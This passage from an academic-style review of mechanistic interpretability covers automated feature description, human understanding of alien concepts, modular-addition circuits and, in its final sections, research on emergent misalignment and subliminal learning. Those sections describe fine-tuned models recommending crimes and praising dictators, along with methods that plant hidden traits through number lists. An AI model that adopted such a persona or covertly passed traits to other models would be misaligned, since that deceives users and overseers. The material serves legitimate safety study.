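Language models can do some of this interpretive work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that writes and refines descriptions of features. The system first drafts a description from texts that strongly activate the feature. It then writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the description is correct and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them all through the model under study. It uses seven measures to find where the description does badly, then revises it.

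The initial description of one feature was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised descriptions all added that the text was in informal French, which was the main thing that activated the feature. For another feature, several quite different descriptions did about equally well, so the system reported them all.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested features of Gemma-2 models and compared each initial description with up to four revisions. A revision ranked first for 63.5% of 1,600 features when GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, 79.2% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. If all five descriptions were equally good, one of the four revisions would rank first 80% of the time by chance. These figures are therefore weak evidence that revising helps, and the French example is more convincing.

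Four of the seven measures also rely on a language model to judge how well a description fits the examples. The model is trained on human writing, so it may rate descriptions more highly when they sound natural to people. That would disadvantage an accurate description of a feature that people have no word for.

A user can also ask the system in ordinary language to find features, such as those related to Spanish. The system then generates prompts labelled by group, for example Spanish and other languages, and looks for features that respond more strongly to one group than to the rest. Like a probe, it therefore finds only features related to distinctions that the user or the system has already specified. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave discovery without such labels to future work.

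### Concepts that people may lack

An unfamiliar mechanism is hardest to discover when it uses concepts that no human has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi extend their conjecture about alien concepts into a broader claim about what people can understand, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. According to its strong form, humans can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of an intelligence that belongs to "some explanatory complexity class". According to its weak form, they can understand most of it. People may need plenty of time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define the complexity class.

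Their argument that mechanistic interpretability depends on the weak form runs roughly as follows:

1. Mechanistic interpretability aims to make networks understandable to people.
2. To understand how a network produces a behaviour, people have to understand the concepts it uses to do so.
3. If people can't understand most of the important concepts, they can't understand most of the important behaviour.
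4. Therefore, mechanistic interpretability can succeed in general only if the weak principle is true.

This argument is convincing for the field as a whole. But a researcher explaining one behaviour only needs the concepts involved in that behaviour to be understandable, so interpretability could explain some behaviours even if the weak principle were false.

The principle resembles an idea of the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps some intelligences can similarly understand any other in their class. But simulating something doesn't require understanding it. Someone with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in a network and still not know why it gave its answer. The principle is also hard to test because the class is undefined. A defender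 could always say that a network nobody can understand lies outside the class.

Kästner and Crook are optimistic for a different reason. They point out that scientists routinely form new concepts, and that biologists have learned to describe many unfamiliar and complex systems. Dufay's concept of two kinds of electricity supports this. But the history of science is a biased sample, because it includes only the concepts that people managed to form.

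### The objection from complexity

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that a useful explanation could be short enough for anyone to grasp. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation of about a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, over a billion times less. If so little text could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks lie.

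They compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on a model with 70 billion weights and found components involved in one task, but these performed less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after the autoencoders had detected harmful intent in users' requests less well than a simple baseline.

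The argument about size is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but much weaker against an explanation of one behaviour. A model may need a lot of space to store the world's capitals, but an account of how it looks them up doesn't need to list them. Kästner and Crook add that researchers don't have to examine every weight, because the same patterns recur. InceptionV1, for example, has detectors for the same kind of curve at different angles.

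The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because an unprecedented behaviour may itself be rare. Rai and colleagues similarly warn that averaging over many examples may only partly recover a mechanism that the model uses on few of them. A short explanation of what usually happens could therefore miss the behaviour that prompted the investigation.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a high-level characteristic, such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. This may be a good way to control a model, but it offers little help with concepts that people lack, because the researcher usually starts with a characteristic that already has a name.

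### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn unfamiliar concepts from a network comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human supervision, and became stronger than any human player. Its concepts therefore need not match those in chess books. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from it. They illustrated each concept with prototype positions, which are good examples of it, and showed these to four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people lack but can learn.

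In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, this suggests that at least some machine concepts are not alien. It also shows that a teacher can convey a concept through examples before anyone has the words to define it. Researchers could perhaps learn an unfamiliar feature in a language model the same way, by studying inputs that activate it until they can predict how it responds to new ones.

However, the study tested only four players, all among the best in the world, so its result is weak evidence about what less expert people could learn. Grandmasters may also improve with practice on any difficult positions. Comparing their progress with that of similar players who had practised on other positions would help show whether these four had learned AlphaZero's concepts in particular.

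The study is also weak evidence for Explanatory Optimism in general, because it doesn't cover concepts that the method failed to extract. The weak principle is that people can understand *most* of what is important, and we can't tell from examples of success how much remains. Chess is also a favourable case, since the rules are simple and grandmasters already know a great deal about the game.

People can also learn a concept from a model without being able to explain the model's mechanism. A grandmaster who finds the right move has learned something useful about the position, but may not know how AlphaZero finds that move. Learning this would take experiments on AlphaZero itself.

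## How was an unfamiliar way of doing arithmetic identified in small networks?

Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, has become a standard test case for mechanistic explanations. A single-layer network can learn it, and researchers know the correct answer for every input. They did not know how the network found those answers until they looked inside it.

### Grokking

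Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder on division by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. They trained the network repeatedly on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised a list of answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this sudden late generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

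A memorised list is no help with new sums, so the network must have acquired a general method.

### Adding by rotation

Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's co-authors, noticed that the network's activations rose and fell in waves as the input numbers increased. Nanda then worked out a method that would explain the waves. The network places the numbers round a circle and adds their angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds by laying lengths end to end.

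The steps are easiest to follow on a twelve-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. To add 9 (at 270°) and 5 (at 150°):

1. The network looks up the cosine and sine of each angle. They are 0 and −1 for 9, and about −0.87 and 0.5 for 5.
2. It combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:
   - cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
   - sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87
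3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(a + b − c), which equals cos(a + b) × cos c + sin(a + b) × sin c. The answer 2, at 60°, scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1, the highest possible score. The answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one, so the network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each number is 14/113 of a full turn from the one before. An answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998 on this circle, because eight such steps nearly complete a turn. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

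### What could have refuted the explanation

Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence. The first was that the network used waves of only a few frequencies. Describing an arbitrary pattern over 113 numbers can take up to 56 frequencies, but the activations that the network assigned to its input numbers noticeably contained only six, and later parts of the network used five of those. A network using an unrelated method would probably have needed many more. Nanda and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because it shows that the network uses these waves but not what it computes with them.

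The weights provided a stricter test. In the identity for cos(a + b), the coefficients of the two products must be equal in size and opposite in sign. The researchers found the directions in the neurons' activations that the final weights use to score answers, and measured the products in each. One direction, at frequency 14, contained 44.6 × cos a × cos b − 43.6 × sin a × sin b. If both signs had been positive, the result would have been the cosine of the difference between the numbers, and the explanation would have been wrong. Across ten such directions, the predicted term accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

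They also examined individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, simple combinations of sines and cosines at one frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. This supported the researchers' claim that the network did a separate computation for each circle. If most neurons had mixed several frequencies, that claim would have been wrong, though the network might still have added by rotation.

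Lastly, they used ablations, removing parts of the network's outputs and measuring the change in loss, which falls as the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Removing any of the five frequencies increased the loss considerably, whereas removing everything else reduced it by 70%. If the explanation had missed an essential part of the method, the second ablation should have increased the loss.

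The explanation also helped account for grokking, a different kind of fact from the evidence that had suggested it. The researchers removed the five frequencies at successive points in training and measured how much worse the network did on the training sums. The damage began to grow after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on unseen sums improved, so the network was already building its general method while it still relied on memorised answers. Weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights during training, removed the memorised answers between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes because they took larger weights to store. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. However, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump in accuracy would come.

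### The Clock and the Pizza

Evidence about how one network works may not apply to another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add numbers modulo 59. Network B was much like Nanda's. Its attention heads multiplied the information they carried by a weight that depended on the input, which helped the network form products such as cos a × cos b. In network A, the researchers fixed those weights, so the network could not multiply in this way. Both networks answered every sum correctly and arranged the numbers in circles.

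Network B used the method that Nanda had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Network A used one that nobody had described before, which they call the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 and 12 + 2 both equal 2. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint between 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1, so both are on the line through the centre from 1 to 7. Every sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line closest to the midpoint. This requires absolute values (numbers without their minus signs) instead of products, and absolute values are easy to build from ReLU, the rule that sets a neuron's total input to zero when it is negative.

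The Pizza has a weakness, which is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though their totals differ. For a single circle, the two methods give an answer c these scores:

- Clock: cos(a + b − c)
- Pizza: |cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of a circle. Several circles with different frequencies make up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

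Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the methods apart:

| Test | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| How little the right answer's score depends on a − b (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| How similarly the output responds to small changes in each input | 99% | 33% |

The Pizza method predicts a low number in the first row, because of the extra factor, and a high one in the second, because averaging treats both inputs alike. The researchers also made network A use one circle at a time and compared its outputs with the two formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. If the researchers had tested only the Clock formula, 75% might have seemed like reasonable support for it. Finding waves, or showing that a few frequencies matter, would probably not have distinguished the two methods, since both rely on a few circles.

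When the researchers gradually varied the strength of attention, networks with more attention tended to use the Clock and those with less the Pizza, and some may have combined the two. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers passed a strict test for whether they arranged the numbers in a circle, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

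According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the ReLU neurons produce the required terms, and Zhong and colleagues described that step for network A only by listing its results for every input, a description no shorter than the network itself. The paper explains this step as approximating an integral, much as adding up thin strips approximates an area. Each neuron shifts both waves by its own amount φ and computes ReLU[cos(a + φ) + cos(b + φ)]. The network multiplies each neuron's result by cos(c + 2φ) and adds up the products. If the shifts are spread evenly, the total is proportional to |cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c), which is the Pizza's score.

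### Two explanations of the same networks

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks that involve combining operations in a group. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the collection, and each operation can be undone by one in the collection. For example, moving a clock's hour hand forward nine hours and then five has the same effect as moving it forward two. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group.

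In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to take two rearrangements and name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn. They argued that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a square table of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. To score a candidate answer, the network multiplies this product by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adds up the numbers on the diagonal, which gives the largest sum when the candidate is right. For clock arithmetic, the matrices describe rotations and contain Nanda's sines and cosines, so his algorithm is a special case of this one.

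Their evidence resembled Nanda's. Two kinds of matrix accounted for 85% of the variation in the network's outputs, and removing the rest did not affect the loss. When they replaced the relevant neurons' activations with the matrix entries that the algorithm predicts, the loss fell by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found that a typical neuron responds only to something like where one object goes. Suppose a neuron detects whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it puts object 1. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which place's object it moves to place 5. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when those places are the same, which means that object 1 ends up in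 place 5. There are 25 combinations of object and place, and knowing which of them hold is enough to identify any rearrangement. All the rearrangements that put object 1 in a given place form a coset, which gives the explanation its name.

Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions, and the results agreed with it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only cosets there are the single numbers and the whole set, so those networks cannot work in this way. The accuracies were nevertheless similar:

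| Intervention | Rearranging five objects | Adding modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the activations for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the first input's activations | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Although the experiments could have refuted the coset account, they could provide little support for it, because a network with a different mechanism gives much the same results. Stander and colleagues had themselves warned that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about interpretability results, even in such a simple setting.

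### How the two accounts fit together

Wu and colleagues found that both accounts had described real properties of the neurons but left out the geometric structure that explains how the neurons work together. Each rearrangement of four objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that rearranges its corners in the same way. For five objects, five evenly spaced points in four dimensions take the place of the corners, and the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had found rearrange these points.

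In the simplest case, there are 25 neurons, one for each pair of points. Each neuron is inactive if the combined rearrangement moves the second point of its pair to the first. When active, it lowers the scores of candidates that would make that move. The neurons therefore fit both the matrix account, because matrices move the points, and the coset account, because the only thing about each input that affects a neuron is where it moves one point.

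This explanation also accounts for why networks learn one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another, which Chughtai and colleagues had found puzzling because the two are the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the first kind can work with a set of five points, while the second needs at least ten, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the first kind and 100 for the second. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it came from the weights of trained networks and not from data on how often they learn each kind of matrix.

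### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations more strictly using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The idea is that anyone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. A program takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation, and calculates an accuracy that the network is certain to reach even if the explanation is false.

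The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores any wrong one in that network, and a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is 10 and the differences can change it by at most 6, the right answer must still win in the real network by at least 4. According to Wu and colleagues' explanation, the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, so one run of the idealised network is enough to find it.

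They trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, and the program that checked this took about a third of the time needed to try every input. The coset explanation could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network.

Wu and colleagues' own explanation also gave no guarantee for about half of the networks. They found that many of these networks departed from the explanation, for example by leaving out some of the pairs of points. All 100 networks had the properties that the earlier studies described, so checking for those properties would not have revealed these departures.

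A guarantee close to the true accuracy is strong evidence for an explanation, because it shows that the real weights are close enough to the idealised ones to produce the same answers. A poor guarantee is much weaker evidence against an explanation. The 0% guarantee for the coset account doesn't mean its observations were false. Wu and colleagues wrote the program that tested this rival account, and they admit they may have made it needlessly pessimistic. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends such proofs as a general test, because they measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

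### Does one description cover all these networks?

Waves appear in networks that differ considerably from Nanda's. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports them in networks trained by an unusual procedure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures also grokked, and it combined waves using the same trigonometric identities.

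Mathematical proofs also show that networks with wave-shaped weights can add. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows that a ReLU network whose weights are cosines with random shifts becomes almost certain to add correctly as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for square waves, which jump between two values, so smoothness does not seem to be essential. Like the hand-built curve detectors, these proofs show only that the mechanism is possible.

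*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and cites Zhong and colleagues' study as one of them. That seems too strong, because many of the networks in that study failed the test for circles.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number below 12 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4, though each remainder alone fits several numbers. Similarly, the neurons of one frequency narrow the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several frequencies together leave one. The paper illustrates this with neurons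 that respond to about every fourth number in one of Zhong's Pizza networks, and finds the same pattern in a Clock network. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) is also cautious about the older distinction, describing the two kinds of transformer only as "claimed to learn" Clocks and Pizzas.

The two methods can share an abstract algorithm and still differ in important ways. The shared description explains why both networks use several frequencies, but not why only the Pizza does poorly on numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed description.

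### What small networks make possible

Nanda and colleagues could check their explanation on all 12,769 sums. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of only ten tokens, so researchers testing an explanation of it have to choose a tiny sample.

Researchers could also state the rival explanations as formulas, because mathematicians already understood the task completely. The Clock and the Pizza predict different numerical values for the same output, so researchers could decide between them by measuring it. They have no comparable theory of what a language model should compute when it summarises a letter.

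The small networks had a single task and very few layers, and researchers could train a hundred of them to see whether an explanation held for more than one. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks, and that even their small network took a lot of manual work to analyse. Proofs also become harder as models grow. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the accumulation of unexplained errors as a key obstacle, and these errors have more chances to build up in a model with many layers.

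Rai and colleagues' circuit for sums in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a list of connections. It doesn't show whether the model rotates points on a circle, recalls memorised sums or does something else. To find out, researchers would need rival explanations that imply different activations or errors, as the Clock and the Pizza do for numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

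## How have surprising behaviours of language models been explained?

Researchers studying full-sized language models usually start with a surprising behaviour and a rough idea of its cause. Since 2025, they have tried to explain why a model trained to write insecure code starts recommending crimes, how a model can acquire a preference for owls from lists of numbers, and whether a model can detect tampering with its activations.

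### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls, secure code and insecure code presented as teaching material, neither of which had this effect. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent purpose of the code seemed to matter.

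Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that bad advice has a similar effect. They work at OpenAI, which develops GPT-4o. After they had trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, a user who needed money quickly got suggestions such as robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They looked for the mechanism in four steps:

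1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o.
2. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
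4. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

The feature with the largest effect responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm.

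Fine-tuning a language model on bad answers about one subject can make it misbehave on others. Some researchers explain this by saying that a model learns to imitate many characters, including unpleasant ones, from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning strengthens an unpleasant character because doing so makes the bad answers in the examples more probable, and the same character also behaves badly on other subjects. Nobody had a precedent for this spread, but researchers already knew that models can play characters.

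Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been well behaved. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the characters come from the original training text, though training a model without such stories would test it more directly.

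### Does "persona" explain or only label?

By Mill's standard, there has to be evidence of the "toxic persona" other than the misbehaviour it is meant to explain. Otherwise the term would mean only "the feature that makes the model misbehave" and would explain nothing.

There is some evidence for this explanation beyond the feature's effect on misalignment. Wang and colleagues selected the feature for that effect, but found that it also responded to villains' speech. When they trained models on a mix of good and bad examples, the feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, while the models still scored zero for misalignment. Visible misalignment took 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. They also fine-tuned reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and some of these mentioned having a "bad boy persona". That is weaker evidence, because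 a model may write such a phrase even when it isn't the reason for the answer.

Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. Since the words of the answer were identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects, including code, and found a small set of directions largely shared across them. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned to misbehave made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

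This is the best evidence that "persona" is more than a label, because Nadaf identified the directions without using any misaligned model. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. The fall to zero therefore doesn't show that the directions are responsible for the spread in particular, since the model hadn't learned the bad advice it would have generalised from. Nadaf also tested only one model. It gave no more misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on the version presented as teaching material, so Nadaf did not reproduce the contrast that the persona account was meant to explain.

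Evidence also suggests that a single persona is too simple an explanation of the fine-tuned models' misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues found that steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models showed a mix of misbehaviour that matched the effects of any one feature.

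A related idea is that all emergently misaligned models share one direction. Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction from each of several fine-tuned models and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Most similarities were above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this depends on the training data. In the model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. They then ablated directions in the model trained on medical advice:

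| Direction ablated | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own | 1.3% |
| The one from the insecure-code model | 15.3% |

If both kinds of training had worked through one shared direction, the last ablation should have helped.

Li and colleagues think that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, and that researchers can predict where it will appear. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from the average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave worse answers to the closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Changing the format but not the content, by rewriting bad advice as code or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

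These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. More importantly, distance predicts which prompts a model will misbehave on, but doesn't explain why it responds to them by recommending crimes instead of merely writing bad code. A model that had learned to play a villain, but did so mostly in conversations like those in its training, would show the same pattern.

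Li and colleagues reply that emergent misalignment can't be a change of persona, because the behaviour of models that are simply told to be evil doesn't correlate with distance (the average correlation was −0.08). But the correlation was +0.69 in one of these models and −0.66 in another, Olmo, whose fine-tuned version had almost the same correlation (−0.65). The comparison therefore doesn't rule out personas, though it counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to one evil character.

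"Persona" seems to explain why bad behaviour on one subject goes with bad behaviour on others, but it explains much less about which bad behaviour appears on which prompt. It also doesn't describe how the feature changes an answer step by step. Wang and colleagues suggest that describing those steps may require work on circuits.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Emergent misalignment begins with bad examples, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data appear unrelated to what the model learns. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student became more likely to say owls when asked for its favourite animal.

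Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals, using 10,000 lists of numbers for each. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about preferences. After training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when given its usual opening instructions.

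The effect mostly disappears if the teacher and student are different models. That suggests the numbers don't contain a message any competent reader could decode. It also suggests an explanation based on how similar networks learn, and Cloud and colleagues supplied a proof of this kind.

### What the proof covers

For example, suppose a model multiplies its two inputs by two weights and adds the products. The teacher and student start with the same weights, and training changes only the teacher's, by 0.3 and 0.1. On an unrelated input, (1, −1), the teacher's output is then 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 higher than the student's.

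The student takes one step towards imitating that output. In this model, the step is proportional to the gap times the input, so the student's weights change by 0.2 × (1, −1) = (0.2, −0.2). To see whether this is partly in the teacher's direction, multiply the two sets of changes item by item and add:

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.04.

The sum is positive, so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction, even though its second weight went the wrong way. The sum can't be negative, because it always equals the square of the gap, in this case 0.2².

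The same is approximately true of a large network if the changes are small. If the teacher's training step improved its performance on some task, the student's step also improves the student's performance on that task, or at least doesn't worsen it, whatever inputs the student learned from. This requires the student and teacher to start with the same weights. If they don't, the gap between their outputs depends partly on their different starting points, and imitating the teacher may move the student in any direction.

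Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that the proof covers a single step from the shared starting point, whereas real training takes many. They tested longer training on a small image classifier that Cloud and colleagues had also used. It has one output for each digit from 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

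This is possible because both sets of outputs depend on the same earlier layers. For the same experiment, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works out how an update on a noise image changes the student's prediction for a real digit through those layers.

At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the change that would help the student match the spare outputs with the change that would help it classify digits. The two changes were aligned at 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When they removed the part of each update that helped with digits, the student still learned to match the spare outputs, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. Removing what would improve accuracy in the short run was bound to lower it somewhat. But almost no transfer remained, so this slight alignment seems to account for nearly all of the transfer, at least in this classifier.

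### From the proof to language models

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism by which one language model can pick up a preference from numbers written by another. Telling the teacher model that it loves cats shifts its activations in a particular direction. This shift makes it talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student model that learns to write the same numbers acquires a similar shift, so it talks about cats too.

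Blank and colleagues calculated the teacher's shift by averaging the difference between its activations with and without the instruction to love cats. When they removed that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the direction to a model without the instruction, students trained on its numbers did acquire the preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect, so they accept that the shift doesn't fully explain it.

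Their account also led to a testable prediction that numbers can't transmit a preference for an animal if adding a direction to the model (steering) can't produce that preference. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, steering success and transmission success had a correlation of 0.75, and preferences for the four animals for which steering never worked were not transmitted. Peacocks were an exception at first, because steering worked well but transmission failed. Transmission worked after ten passes through the data instead of two.

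The same account explains why transmission between different models fails, since the effect of a shift on unrelated numbers depends on the model. When Blank and colleagues steered a model in its own direction for a trait, it became better at predicting the numbers it had written under that trait. But steering the model OLMo in its own direction for the trait made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

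These experiments fit the proof less well. They used LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was weak at very low or very high ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect in three models when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, they found the effect when the training method adjusted the step size separately for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights. Other researchers report that plain gradient descent can work with careful settings.

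The proof covers plain gradient descent on all the weights, so the effect failed to appear under the conditions closest to the proof. This result is consistent with the proof, which rules out only movement away from the trait and doesn't guarantee that movement towards it will be large enough to notice. Researchers therefore can't use the proof to explain why the effect is strong in some language models and absent in others, and depend on experiments instead.

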